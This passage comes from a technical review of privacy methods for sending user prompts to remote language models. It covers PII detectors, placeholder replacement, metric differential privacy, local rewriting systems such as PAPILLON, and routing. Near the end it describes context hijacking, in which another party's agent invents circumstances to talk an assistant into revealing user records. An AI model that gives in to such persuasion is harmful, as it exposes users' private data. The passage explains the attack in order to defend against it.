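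Precision on medical and legal questions is low partly because that benchmark labels only details about the person asking, so flagging a relative's name counts as an error. A little training on examples from the same domain corrects most of this, which suggests that developers should label a few hundred messages from their own domain before choosing a detector.

Detection performance also depends on the type of detail. In the customer-support messages, Uppala reports that Privacy Filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but only 0.39 for names and 0.30 for addresses. On medical questions, its overall score was 0.46, higher than Presidio's 0.27 but well below the 0.70 for GPT-4o, a remote model that could not itself serve as the minimiser.

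Wording also makes a large difference to whether a model finds a private detail. De Bourcy and colleagues tested a model on short synthetic sentences, some of which contained a clue such as "my phone number is". Recall was 86% when the clue came just before the detail, 71% when it came just after and 58% when there was no clue. For phone numbers alone, the figures were 92%, 57% and 32%. The model also found only 67% of details in which the digits were spelled out as words.

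Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, present a smaller Cisco detector that they plan to release. It covers 12 types of structured identifier, such as passport and card numbers, but not names or postal addresses. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most one real chat in a thousand for each type, then compared recall. Cisco's model came first in 11 of 14 comparisons under Hsu and Berlin's own labels and in 9 of 14 under the benchmarks' original labels. It took 20 milliseconds per message on a graphics processor, compared with 174 for Privacy Filter.

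The same tests show how much a score depends on the labels. One benchmark labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin do not count it as one. With this and similar label changes, a rival model, Fastino GLiNER2, went from 20% to 83% recall on passport numbers without any change in its output. Published recall figures are therefore comparable only when the labels and the false-alarm rate are the same.

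### Seven replacements

Once a minimiser finds a detail that should not be sent unchanged, it has roughly seven options. The examples below use Priya's request.

| Replacement | Example | What the recipient learns | What can break | Can software restore the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "I have appointments every Tuesday" | Nothing, unless the gap gives it away | The answer omits the detail or invents one | No, because nothing marks its place |
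| Typed placeholder | The Royal Marsden becomes HOSPITAL_1 | The type of detail and where it recurs | Any step that needs the value | Yes, if the placeholder returns intact |
| Consistent pseudonym | Daniel Osei is "Mark Bell" in every message | Which messages concern the same person | Steps that depend on the real name | Yes, with a table |
| Generalisation | "a hospital" | A vaguer true fact | Advice becomes less specific | Rarely, because the words are too ordinary |
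| Realistic substitute | "Moorfields Eye Hospital" | A plausible false fact | The recipient treats it as true | Yes, with a table |
| Format-preserving encryption | 48213 becomes 90467 | The format and, usually, repeated values | Any step that uses the digits | Yes, with the key |
| Random word replacement | "appointments" becomes "meetings" | Something close to the original, or the original itself | Grammar, meaning and formats | Not reliably |

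No single option suits the whole message. Placeholders work for the two people and the two numbers, because the remote model only has to put them in the right places. PLACE_1 would disclose less about the hospital than HOSPITAL_1. The dates should stay unchanged, since generalising them to "this spring" would make the Tuesdays impossible to count, and realistic false dates would probably give the wrong total.

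Detectors that mask by type easily make this last mistake. In OpenAI's example of Privacy Filter, an email confirms a product launch on 18 September 2026, and the filter replaces the date with a private-date placeholder. A remote model could then polish the email's style but not check the date against a schedule.

Placeholders also make text harder to read. In *Guarding Your Conversations*, Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025) argue that placeholders leave confusing gaps, and they have a local model reword the query instead. In early tests, their local models sometimes added details the user had not supplied, so the researchers added an instruction forbidding this.

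### Restoring the answer

To restore the original details, the minimiser keeps a table on the trusted side that pairs each placeholder with the detail it replaced, such as PERSON_1 with Daniel Osei.

Each person or thing needs its own replacement. In OpenAI's example email, the recipient, Jordan, and the sender, Maya Chen, both become the same unnumbered placeholder, so a table could not be used to work out which of them a reply refers to. Using the same replacement each time also lets whoever receives the data count how often something appears. Uzor and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 masked synthetic records of 1,000 patients and always replaced an illness such as malaria with the same string. Counts of each illness and of patients per doctor remained highly accurate.

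Simple search-and-replace can't restore the original details if the remote model alters a placeholder. A model writing in German or Polish may add a case ending to PERSON_1, and a model asked to thank two colleagues may merge their placeholders into "Persons 1 and 2". Software can catch some of these changes by searching for near matches and refusing to send an email that still contains a placeholder. Realistic names are easier for a model to inflect, but it may return only part of a name, so the replacement table needs an entry for "Mark" as well as "Mark Bell".

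Errors are harder to notice when the remote model has to reason about a placeholder. If Priya asks for a list of colleagues in alphabetical order, the model will sort PERSON_1 before PERSON_2, whatever their names are. When the real names are restored, the list looks normal but is in the wrong order. The trusted side has to do any step that depends on the hidden value, such as sorting names or choosing between "Mr" and "Ms".

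### Encryption for formats and noise for values

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces each sensitive item according to whether the answer depends on the item's format or its value. The system first labels each item's type, since "53" may be an age in one sentence and a house number in another. If only the format matters, as with a card number, it uses format-preserving encryption, which turns a 16-digit number into another 16-digit number and can be reversed with a secret key held on the trusted side. If the value matters, as with an age or a salary, it adds random noise so that the recipient sees a number close to the real one.

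Suppose a 50-year-old man who earns 500,000 a year asks for a retirement plan. Preempt might send an age of 52 and a salary of 480,000. The advice would still suit someone in his position, but its exact sums would be wrong, and changing 52 back to 50 in the reply would not recalculate them.

The researchers define privacy through a game. An attacker chooses two prompts, receives the sanitised version of one and guesses which it was. The attacker's advantage is 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 if the attacker always guesses correctly. The two prompts must match in everything that the method openly leaks. Redaction leaks only the surrounding text, while encryption can also leak an item's length or format. The encryption is deterministic, so a card number encrypted twice with the same key and format produces the same output.

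In tests of Preempt, answers to questions about retrieved documents were 100% accurate, and GPT-4o's German translations of sanitised text scored almost the same as its translations of the original. Answers to questions about long documents had a similarity of 0.934 to those from unsanitised text. But Preempt protects only items that are sensitive by themselves, mainly numbers and codes. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave facts that emerge from context to future work, so a mention of the Royal Marsden would need another method.

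### Metric differential privacy for words

The noise in Preempt follows a rule called metric differential privacy, which other researchers have applied to words. A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Let d(x₁, x₂) be the distance between two words. A random replacement method M satisfies the rule if, for any two input words and any output word y,

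Pr[M(x₁) = y] ≤ e^(ε · d(x₁, x₂)) × Pr[M(x₂) = y]

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much the output may reveal, and a smaller value gives more privacy. Suppose the distance from "driver" to "courier" is 0.5 and from "driver" to "surgeon" is 3. A recipient starts out thinking two words are equally likely to be the original, then sees the replacement and tries to work out which it was. The table gives the highest confidence the rule allows the recipient to reach.

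| ε | "Driver" or "courier" | "Driver" or "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 65% |
| 1 | 62% | 95% |
| 5 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, the recipient cannot be sure whether Priya's neighbour is a driver or a courier but may be almost certain that he is not a surgeon. This is intentional, because a replacement with a similar meaning keeps the text useful.

The guarantee does not depend on a detector, since the method treats every word. But the guarantee covers one word at a time, and its limits multiply over a message, so a long text can reveal much more than a single word. The method can also return the original word without violating the guarantee. If a user sends the same message repeatedly with fresh noise, the recipient can average the versions to reduce the noise. And because distances between words differ across language models, the same ε may hide much less with one model than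 with another.

Carpentier, Asghar and colleagues (2024), in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, show how sanitisation can corrupt details that have a fixed format. They sanitised a paragraph containing the birth date, address, card number and email address of a fictional person, Emily Carter. At ε = 100, her birthday moved by one day, stray words appeared in the card number, and the email address lost the dot before "com". Her house number, street and town were unchanged. At ε = 35, the paragraph was unreadable.

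This method works badly for dates and email addresses because the model splits them into pieces and the method changes each piece separately. Although a word with a similar meaning may work as well as the original, an email address that is nearly right is useless, and a birthday that is off by one day still reveals roughly when someone was born. Placeholders or format-preserving encryption hide such details better and allow the originals to be restored exactly.

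### Predicting whether a sanitised prompt is worth sending

The value of ε does not predict how much sanitising a particular prompt will degrade the model's answer. When Carpentier and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to summarise news articles sanitised at ε = 500, a fifth of the summaries had a similarity below 0.25 to the original article, and another fifth scored above 0.62. A user could therefore pay for many useless answers.

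The researchers therefore added a check on the trusted side. A small local model does the task twice, once with the original prompt and once with the sanitised one. A statistical model then uses ε and the similarities between these texts to predict how good the remote model's answer will be. If the predicted quality is poor, nothing is sent to the remote model and the user gets the local model's answer to the original prompt.

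The tests used summaries and French translations of 1,500 articles. The largest gain was for translation by Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 25% of the predictions made from ε alone were too optimistic by more than 0.1. This fell to 13% with the check, and to 5% when the local model also corrected the sanitised text before sending it. The gain was smaller in other settings, for example from 14% to 9% for some summaries. The method also needs a task whose results software can score without a reference answer, and the scores measured similarity of meaning, not reader satisfaction.

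While building the check, Carpentier and colleagues found a problem in a widely cited method by Feyisetan and colleagues, which adds noise to a word's vector and then outputs the word nearest to the result. Searching a large vocabulary for the nearest word is slow, so many programs use a faster approximate search that sometimes returns a different word. The original paper does not mention approximation, but its results could be reproduced only with an approximate search.

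With an exact search, the method returned the original word more than 99% of the time, on average, at ε = 25 or higher. At ε = 19, it returned "encryption" unchanged in 995 of 1,000 attempts, compared with 315 for the approximate search. Most of the apparent protection came from the approximate search, which is a software shortcut. The formula allows the method to return the original word this often, because at ε = 25 and a distance of 1, one word can be about 72 billion times as likely as another to produce a given output. Anyone who relies on such a method should count how many words it changes. For their own tests, Carpentier and colleagues used a later version that adds a random choice among the nearest words.

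### Replacing words without changing the answer

*Anti-adversarial Learning* (Li, Yin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents PromptObfus, which masks names, places and organisations, as well as rare words, which are more likely to identify someone. A local language model proposes ten words for each gap, and the program discards any that are too close in meaning to the original. A second local model, standing in for the remote one, estimates how sensitive the task's result is to each remaining candidate, and the program picks the one with the least effect.

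The main privacy test used 400 counselling dialogues that GPT-4 wrote, with questions for GPT-4o-mini to answer. An attacker tried to infer each speaker's occupation from the sanitised text. The setting k controls how much of the text PromptObfus replaces.

| Method | Correct answers | Occupation inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 96.9% | 60.25% |
| Presidio | 96.9% | 55.0% |
| Random replacement | 90.0% | 46.25% |
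| PromptObfus, k = 0.1 | 96.0% | 45.75% |
| PromptObfus, k = 0.3 | 90.5% | 17.25% |

The paper's summary reports 96.0% accuracy and a 62.7% reduction in successful inferences, but at different settings. The accuracy was measured at k = 0.1, where the attacker still inferred nearly half of the occupations. The reduction is relative to random replacement and was measured at k = 0.3, where accuracy was 90.5%. That is still a good result, because PromptObfus protected occupations far better than random replacement did at about the same accuracy.

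The method suits tasks with short answers, such as sorting a text by topic. In one example, a 39-year-old driver in Toronto became "a commercial assistant in LA". A remote model could still judge that person's mood, but it could not recommend a clinic near them. Replacements like these would also put false details in Priya's email, which has to contain the correct facts.

### Generalising until at least five people fit

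Grötzner and Tippe use generalisation to stop a reader from identifying the person behind a prompt. They adopt the ICO's "motivated intruder" test, in which the intruder is competent and can search public records and social media. A prompt passes if at least five real people could fit its description. The language model estimates this number from its general knowledge, without an actual count.

The model follows written definitions based on the GDPR and German trade-secret law, and works through four steps in order:

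1. Remove sensitive details that add nothing to the request.
2. Substitute consistent fictional names for direct identifiers and confidential project names.
3. Generalise details that could identify someone in combination.
4. Redact whatever still leaves a group smaller than five.

The model then checks the whole text again for combinations of details that could identify someone. In one prompt, a student mentioned TU Berlin, a final grade of 1.2 and a particular scholarship. The model judged that these together pointed to one person, so it changed the university to "a German technical university" and the grade to "a very good final grade".

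Human raters compared answers to the original prompts with answers to the rewritten ones. Rewriting caused a severe loss of answer quality in 18% of cases and a moderate loss in 15%, compared with 22% and 20% for Presidio. It did much better than Presidio on long personal stories, with severe loss in 15% of cases against 41%, but worse on prompts full of technical identifiers, with 28% against 16%. In one of these technical prompts, the user asked about an error code in a photo editor. The rewriting model replaced the program's name with an invented one but kept the code, so the remote model could not interpret it.

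Hiding someone in a group of five also protects them less than it may seem. The researchers deliberately allow a prompt to reveal a medical condition as long as it does not reveal whose it is. "A cancer hospital in London" would pass, since thousands of people fit. But if Priya is logged in to an account in her own name, the provider already knows who is asking. Even without an account, the estimate of how many people fit can be doubtful. Raters could not agree whether five people matched the description of a doctoral student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity.

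The larger obstacle is where to run the model. These tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of a local model, although it runs on Google's servers. Grötzner and Tippe tried three small Gemma models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on an ordinary graphics card. These models agreed with human labels on implied sensitive data no better than chance, but they date from the first half of 2025, so newer small models may do better.

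## Using a local model to rewrite prompts for a remote one

A local model can rewrite the user's request as a new prompt that asks for the same help but reveals less, instead of replacing private details one at a time. The remote model answers this prompt without seeing the original request. The local model then uses the answer and the original request to write the final reply.

For Priya's email, the local model might send "Write a short, polite email telling a manager about appointments every Tuesday from 3 March to 14 April 2026, and say how many Tuesdays that is." The remote model counts the Tuesdays and drafts the email. The local model then adds the names and numbers, and the hospital if Priya wants it mentioned. It doesn't need a table of placeholders because it still has her original message. But the result now depends on the local model both to leave the right things out of the prompt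 and to avoid spoiling a good answer when it writes the final reply.

### PAPILLON and the PUPA queries

In *PAPILLON*, Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) named this task privacy-conscious delegation and built a system and a dataset for it. The dataset, PUPA, contains 901 real queries from WildChat conversations about job and visa applications, company finances and quoted emails, where people often paste in names and employers word for word. The researchers had a model redact each query and used the redacted words as its list of private details, about three per query. They used 237 queries for testing and the other 664 for development.

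The system, PAPILLON, has two modules that run on the same local model. The Prompt Creator writes the prompt for the remote model, and the Information Aggregator writes the final reply. The researchers did not train the local model. They used an optimiser, a program that tries different instructions for the two modules and keeps the ones that score best. It ran 200 trials with 300 of the development queries, using this score:

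(Qual − Leak + Form) / 2

Qual is 1 if a judge model finds the final reply at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 reply in WildChat, and 0 if not. Leak is the share of the query's private details that appear in the prompt sent to the remote model. Form is 1 if the text sent is a proper prompt, without a preamble.

Suppose a query has four private details. If a well-formed prompt reveals one of them and leads to a good reply, the score is (1 − 0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.875. A prompt scores 0.5 if it reveals nothing but leads to a poor reply, or if it reveals all four details and leads to a good one. The optimiser therefore treats a poor reply and complete disclosure as equally bad, which many users would not.

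The best results came from Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, with GPT-4o-mini as the remote one.

| Arrangement | Replies at least as good as the original | Private details sent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything sent to GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON after optimisation | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| Redacted query sent to GPT-4o-mini | 77.2% | 0% |
| PAPILLON before optimisation | 71.8% | 17.4% |

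Better instructions alone raised quality by almost 14 points and more than halved leakage. Other researchers later found higher leakage when they tested PAPILLON on different data.

### When delegation is worth its leakage

On these queries, PAPILLON clearly produces better answers than redacting the prompts and sending them to GPT-4o-mini, but so does running Llama-3.1-8B alone on the device, which sends no data out.

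PAPILLON scores four percentage points higher than the local model alone, which is nine or ten more good replies out of 237. It disclosed 7.5% of the about 710 private details in these queries, or a little over 50. That is roughly five or six private details for each additional good reply. A difference of ten replies could be partly due to chance.

The local model seems to determine most of the quality. Siyan and colleagues sent the same rewritten prompts to four remote models. The scores ranged from 64.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 91.0% for GPT-4-turbo when the models received the full queries directly, but only from 83.8% to 87.4% when they were used inside PAPILLON. Such a large role for the local model is plausible for emails and job applications, which a model with 8 billion parameters can write reasonably well without help.

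Delegation should be more useful for tasks that the local model does badly, so phones that can run only a very small model have the most to gain from it. However, such models are also the least able to rewrite prompts safely. With Llama-3.2-1B, PAPILLON produced good replies to only 58.0% of queries and sent 39.3% of the private details to the remote model. Before optimisation, the replies were worse but 27.8% of the details leaked.

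Larger models made mistakes too. When one user wanted a text message about a customer's clothes paraphrased, PAPILLON sent the remote model a request to paraphrase "the message" but left out the message itself. When another user wanted an email rewritten, PAPILLON sent a question about cheap transport. Mistral-Small, with 22 billion parameters, was better at hiding people's names than nationalities or company names. It was also worse at hiding private details in text that the user wanted translated.

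The cost of the remote model was not a serious obstacle. The bill for all 237 queries rose from 6.3 to 7.6 US cents because the replies were longer, even though the prompts were shorter. These figures exclude the cost of running the local model.

These models date from 2024, and both local and remote models have improved since, so the figures can't show whether delegation is worthwhile for a current assistant. A developer should first run the local model alone on typical tasks. If its answers are nearly as good as the remote model's, delegation adds risk for little benefit.

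### Estimating how many people fit a prompt

PUPA's leakage figure counts explicit details such as names, but a prompt with none of these can still identify someone. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Siyan, Yu and Hirschberg, August 2026) adds an estimate of how many people fit the description in a prompt. This number is called k, after k-anonymity, the idea that a person is harder to identify in a larger group of people with the same recorded details. The paper's score increases with k, whereas Grötzner and Tippe's test used a fixed minimum of five people.

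A model first extracts the personal facts that population statistics might cover, such as a job or a town. It then orders them so that each estimate can take earlier facts into account. GPT-5-mini estimates the starting population and the share of people who match each fact, and the program multiplies these figures.

A prompt might reveal that its writer is a pregnant nurse in Austin, Texas. In this example, with invented figures, the city has a million people, 1% are nurses and 3% of those nurses are pregnant, so k is 300. The score is log₂(k) / log₂(400,000,000), or 0.29. The 400 million is the researchers' figure for all English speakers, and the program also uses it when a prompt contains too little information to estimate k. The logarithm keeps moderate risks distinct. A group of 1,000 scores 0.35 and a group of 100,000 scores 0.58, whereas dividing k by 400 million would give almost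 zero for both.

The researchers added this score to PAPILLON's objective and removed the term for explicit leakage. They optimised the instructions on 166 real queries in which people described themselves, then tested six local models on the 237 PUPA queries. The table shows three of the six models, with anonymity scores multiplied by 100.

| Local model | Good replies, before and after | Private details sent, before and after | Anonymity score, before and after |
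|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2%, 67.4% | 29.1%, 11.0% | 94.7, 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7%, 82.8% | 24.9%, 35.8% | 96.0, 94.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4%, 79.7% | 35.1%, 66.5% | 93.7, 89.4 |

Explicit leakage fell for two of the six models and rose for four. The anonymity scores were nearly all above 90 from the start and barely changed. The researchers suggest that many rewritten prompts contained nothing the program could estimate, so it defaulted to the full 400 million. If so, the optimiser had little room to improve the new score, and nothing in the objective discouraged it from sending names. An estimate like this should therefore supplement a count of explicit details. It also relies on GPT-5-mini's recall of demographics, which the researchers have not calibrated against real statistics.

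In these experiments the estimate only influenced how the local model rewrote prompts, and every request went to the remote model. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* mentions that a local model could be more selective about which requests it sends. For example, an assistant could answer a request locally if too few people fit the description. A local model would have to make the estimate, because using GPT-5-mini would disclose the original request.

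### Routing sensitive requests to the local model

*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that chooses one of three routes for each request. Harmless prompts go unchanged to the remote model, the most sensitive stay on the device, and the rest take a mixed route.

PRISM first uses a detector such as Presidio to find names, places and similar items. Each type has a fixed weight, and the sum of the weights is the prompt's risk score. If the prompt contains a person's name or a first-person word such as "I", PRISM also flags every item for protection. It would flag "Tokyo" in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo for three days" but not in "Which country is Tokyo located in?" A small trained classifier then chooses the route from the score and the flags. The flagging rule is crude, since "The Leeds plant will close in May" may be a trade secret but would not trigger it.

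On the mixed route, PRISM randomly changes the type and value of each flagged item. The remote model writes an outline from the altered prompt, and the local model completes it using the original. For the most sensitive items, the paper's formulas assign almost the whole privacy budget to the type. A larger budget means less noise, so a person's name would usually become another name chosen at random. The paper instead describes the noise as hiding the type of these items, which would probably be less useful.

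The tests used 160 prompts and a laptop with a graphics card. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Arrangement | Answer quality | Time | Energy used by the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything sent to the remote model | 8.14 | 5.1 seconds | 296 joules |
| PRISM | 6.88 | 7.9 seconds | 687 joules |
| Local model only | 5.09 | 17.8 seconds | 1,574 joules |

PRISM saves time and energy by using the local model less. A quarter of the prompts were general-knowledge questions with no private information, and the averages do not show results for sensitive requests separately. Zhan and colleagues also do not report any measurements of leakage. They prove a limit on what the noise reveals about each item, but the proof does not cover a sensitive prompt that the router wrongly sends unchanged.

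A router can also work sentence by sentence. In *Privacy-R1* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a small network reads the whole request, then sends each sentence to either the local or the remote model. The local model combines the results. The network first learns a cautious rule, which keeps every sentence with a private detail on the device. Further training then rewards it for useful exceptions:

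reward = task success − λ × (share of private details leaked)²

The score is task success, which is 1 or 0, minus a penalty of λ (lambda) times the square of the fraction of private details leaked. At the default λ of 5, leaking a tenth of the details subtracts 0.05 and leaking half subtracts 1.25. Revealing up to about 45% of a request's private details can therefore raise the score if it turns a failed reply into a good one. Even so, squaring the leakage greatly reduced severe leaks. With an unsquared penalty, 16.2% of test requests leaked more than four-fifths of their private details, compared with 1.1% with the squared one, at almost the same average quality.

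A developer can directly control the balance between reply quality and leakage by adjusting λ. In a test with Qwen2-7B as the local model, using medical conversations to which GPT-5 had added invented personal details, raising λ from 1 to 20 reduced leakage from 15.5% to 1.2% but also reduced the share of good replies from 90.1% to 79.2%.

On the PUPA queries, with Llama-3.1-8B, the router produced good replies to 86.1% of requests and leaked 4.5% of private details, slightly better than PAPILLON on both counts. Its share of good replies was 4.6 points higher than the 81.5% that Siyan and colleagues measured for the local model alone. Hui and colleagues' comparison gives a gain of 14.3 points because it uses 71.8% for the local model, which is the figure for PAPILLON before optimisation. Their local-only figures for three other models also match PAPILLON's unoptimised results.

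Companies may have more than two places to send a request. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (Langiu, 2026) proposes four levels of trust: untrusted free services, ordinary commercial services, services hosted in a suitable jurisdiction, and the organisation's own machines. The riskier a prompt remains after rewriting, the more trusted its destination must be.

A local model can miss secrets when it rewrites a prompt. In Langiu's test on artificial prompts, a local model with 7 billion parameters let through 420 of 3,250 planted secrets (12.9%). All 420 were in long technical documents such as server logs, where it missed a third of the secrets. On 50 of the hardest prompts, a 30-billion-parameter model missed 54.4% of the secrets, while one with 70 billion missed 1.2%. This is a single-author preprint, and other models might do better. Keys and network addresses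 have fixed formats, so a pattern-based check before the prompt is sent would be an easy precaution.

The choice between the local and remote model can itself reveal a prompt's topic. For example, if health questions always stay on the device, a record that the local model answered may reveal that the question was about health. Hiding the logs may not be enough, because *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) cites evidence that an observer can identify which model served a request from encrypted traffic alone.

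### Sorting details before rewriting

PAPILLON's Prompt Creator has a general instruction to protect privacy. In Ngong and colleagues' method, the local model sorts the sensitive details into essential and non-essential before it rewrites the prompt. They tried this with three models, without further training, that a user could run locally.

In the dynamic version of the sorting, the model judges each phrase by its role in the request. In the structured version, the user or developer can also list types of information that the model must always protect, such as age or social security number. The structured version is more predictable, but it protects the listed types even when a task needs one of them.

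The paper's example shows how hard it can be to separate essential details from non-essential ones. Jane, a single parent of two who has just been diagnosed with diabetes, asks for affordable treatment options. The dynamic version marks "diabetes" as essential and her name, her family and "affordable" as non-essential. The suggested prompt is about managing a health condition and finding treatment options for diabetes. Omitting "affordable" keeps Jane's finances private, but the remote model might now recommend treatments she can't afford.

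In a human evaluation, about 76% of participants preferred the rewritten prompts to the originals. Jane could also put "affordable" back before sending the prompt if she noticed it was missing.

### A reward for keeping what matters

Huang and colleagues use the same division into essential and non-essential details, but train a model to follow it. Training required many reliably labelled examples, so they built DelegateCI-Bench, a set of 3,167 requests.

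Most of the 2,217 general requests are synthetic, and 345 are real WildChat queries. For the synthetic ones, a program first chose a subject, a task and two lists of details, one essential and one non-essential. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a natural message containing both lists. GPT-4o sorted the details in the message without seeing the lists, and the researchers kept the message only if its sorting largely matched them. Some messages are deliberately confusing. For example, the same type of information may be essential for one person and unnecessary for another. The other 950 requests are medical exam questions with irrelevant personal details added.

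The rewriter is Qwen-2.5-3B, a model small enough for many personal devices. During training it wrote eight versions of each prompt, and the training method, GRPO, made the versions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a rewrite is:

−1, if it reveals any non-essential private detail

ρ^α × min(1, e^(1 − length / target length)), if it reveals none

Here ρ (rho) is the share of essential details that the rewrite retains, and α (alpha) is an exponent between 0 and 1. The target length comes from a reference rewrite by a stronger model. Without the length penalty, the rewriter could add text that might cover more essential details.

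Suppose a mother writes, "My husband has moved out and I've lost my job, but I'm taking my daughter on a six-hour hike in hot weather. She's allergic to peanuts and we have no cool box. What snacks should I pack?" The essential details are the length of the hike, the heat, the allergy and the lack of a cool box. The separation and the job loss are non-essential. This example uses a target of 18 words and, because the paper gives only a range for α, an illustrative value of 0.5.

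| Rewrite | Essential details kept | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What snacks suit a six-hour hike in hot weather, without a cool box, for someone allergic to peanuts?" | 4 of 4 | 18 words | 1 |
| The same without the cool box | 3 of 4 | 14 words | 0.75^0.5 = 0.87 |
| All four details, with padding | 4 of 4 | 27 words | e^(−0.5) = 0.61 |
| "What snacks are good for hot weather?" | 1 of 4 | 7 words | 0.25^0.5 = 0.5 |
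| All four details and the job loss | 4 of 4 | Any | −1 |

The exponent makes the first essential detail worth more than later ones, which gives the model a clearer signal early in training. But it also gives the seven-word rewrite half the maximum reward, even though that rewrite leaves out the allergy. The reward is based on the number of details kept and doesn't account for how dangerous it would be to omit a particular one.

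Huang and colleagues call the privacy term a hard constraint. Within a single rewrite, no other gain can make up for a leak, but training maximises the average reward, and accepting some risk of a leak can still raise that average. In this example, adding the fourth essential detail raises the reward from 0.87 to 1. If the longer wording also leaked something with probability p, its average reward would be 1 − 2p, which exceeds 0.87 whenever p is below about 7%. A developer who wants a firmer limit could increase the penalty or check the finished prompt with separate software.

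### How the trained rewriter compares

The researchers tested the rewriter on 1,600 held-out requests, with GPT-4o as the remote model. They counted leakage per request, and only for non-essential details. For general requests, utility is the share of final answers that a judge model rated at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the full request. For medical questions, it is the share answered correctly. In this table, Llama-3.1-8B writes the final answer locally, except in the rows for Presidio and for sending everything, where GPT-4o's answer is final.

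| Method | General: leakage | General: utility | Medical: leakage | Medical: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything sent | All sent | 100% | All sent | 79.5% |
| Local model only | None | 87.2% | None | 60.7% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 3.0% | 92.2% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| Ngong and colleagues' method | 5.1% | 92.7% | 28.5% | 62.8% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 94.3% | 4.2% | 66.7% |

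The trained rewriter had the highest utility of the protected methods on both sets, but on general requests it leaked more often than PAPILLON or the method of Ngong and colleagues. PAPILLON's 3.0% is hard to reconcile with the 4.6% leak rate for all non-essential details in the same results, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

The medical questions separate the methods more clearly, because they contain sensitive details that the answer depends on. The trained rewriter retained 71.0% of the essential details in these questions, compared with 41.9% for the method of Ngong and colleagues. Surprisingly, Presidio retained 95.3% and leaked less than the trained rewriter. The irrelevant details added to these questions were probably of types that Presidio detects. On the general set, where people describe their lives in ordinary language, Presidio leaked something in nine requests out of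 ten.

The quality of the final answer depends heavily on the local model that writes it. With the same rewriter and remote model, medical utility was 66.7% when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answer, 62.0% with Qwen-2.5-7B and 41.2% with Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Since the rewritten prompts were the same, the smallest model must have turned many correct remote answers into wrong ones. Averaged over both sets, the smallest model reached 65.4% with the trained rewriter, 12.5 points better than working alone but well below Presidio's 76.7%. With a very small local model, it may be better to show the user the remote answer directly and restore private details with simple software.

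Huang and colleagues also retrained the rewriter with parts of the reward removed and found that it needed both the privacy term and the term for essential details. Without the privacy term, it learned to copy most of the input, and leakage rose six- to eightfold. Without the other term, it learned to write nearly empty prompts, which leaked little but retained only 29.9% of the essential details in medical questions.

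The comparison gives the trained rewriter one advantage, because the test detects leaks in the same way as the training reward, by looking for all the words of a private detail or for a phrase with a similar meaning. Only the trained rewriter had a chance to learn what this detector misses. When a model judge also looked for inferences and combinations of clues, it found some privacy problem in 68.4% of the trained rewriter's prompts, close to the 70.4% for the method of Ngong and colleagues. A developer should therefore test a trained rewriter with a detector that wasn't used in its training.

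### Hiding the task itself

Even a rewrite that keeps only essential details reveals to the remote model what the user wants to do, and that may be the secret. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority that has to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even if the authority removes every name and number, the request still suggests an emergency.

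Their system, PriCon, disguises the whole problem. The local model expresses it in neutral mathematical terms, then turns it into a different story with the same structure, such as dividing computer chips among jobs in a data centre. The remote model returns a method for solving the chip problem. The local model keeps a private record of what each part of the story stands for, and uses it to apply the method to the hospitals and their real figures. If the type of calculation is also secret, PriCon changes that too, for example by presenting the allocation as finding the shortest path through a network. Follow-up questions use the same invented story.

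In tests on 100 tasks, a remote model's first guess at the real purpose was right 93–99% of the time when only the sensitive values had been removed. Hiding the real request among decoys reduced this to 3–30%, and PriCon reduced it to almost zero. *ReCast* (2026) applies a related idea to problems that include images and other media.

These disguises work only if the problem's structure stays the same when the story changes and the local model can translate the solution back. Scheduling, budgeting and allocation problems may qualify. Priya's email does not, because a remote model cannot draft a message about missed Tuesdays without learning that someone will miss them.

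## Restricting which user records an agent can see

A remote model that receives a rewritten prompt usually just answers it, but a restaurant, an insurer or another company's agent may ask questions, so the assistant has to decide during the conversation which of the user's details to share. If the assistant's prompt contains all the user's records, the other party can try to persuade the assistant that the situation justifies sharing details the task does not need. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this context hijacking.

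Training a model to refuse does not solve the problem, because almost every private detail is appropriate to share with someone. A developer can train a model to refuse every request for bomb-making instructions, but an assistant should tell a doctor about the user's medication and not tell a restaurant. It works out which case applies partly from what the other party writes. An attacker can therefore obtain private details by describing false circumstances in which the model's privacy rule would allow disclosure, as phishing emails do with people.

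Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often have broader permissions than any single task requires, and that files usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent can read all of any file it can open. Some databases use purpose-based access control, which checks each request against the purpose for which an organisation collected the data. However, nobody can write rules in advance for every task a user might think of. AirGapAgent instead has a language model select which user data the agent can see.

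### Selecting records before the conversation

AirGapAgent's minimiser reads the user's task and selects records from the user's store of labelled items, such as "allergies: peanuts". A separate conversational model has only those records to answer each question from the third party.

Plain agent: answer = A(q, t, U)

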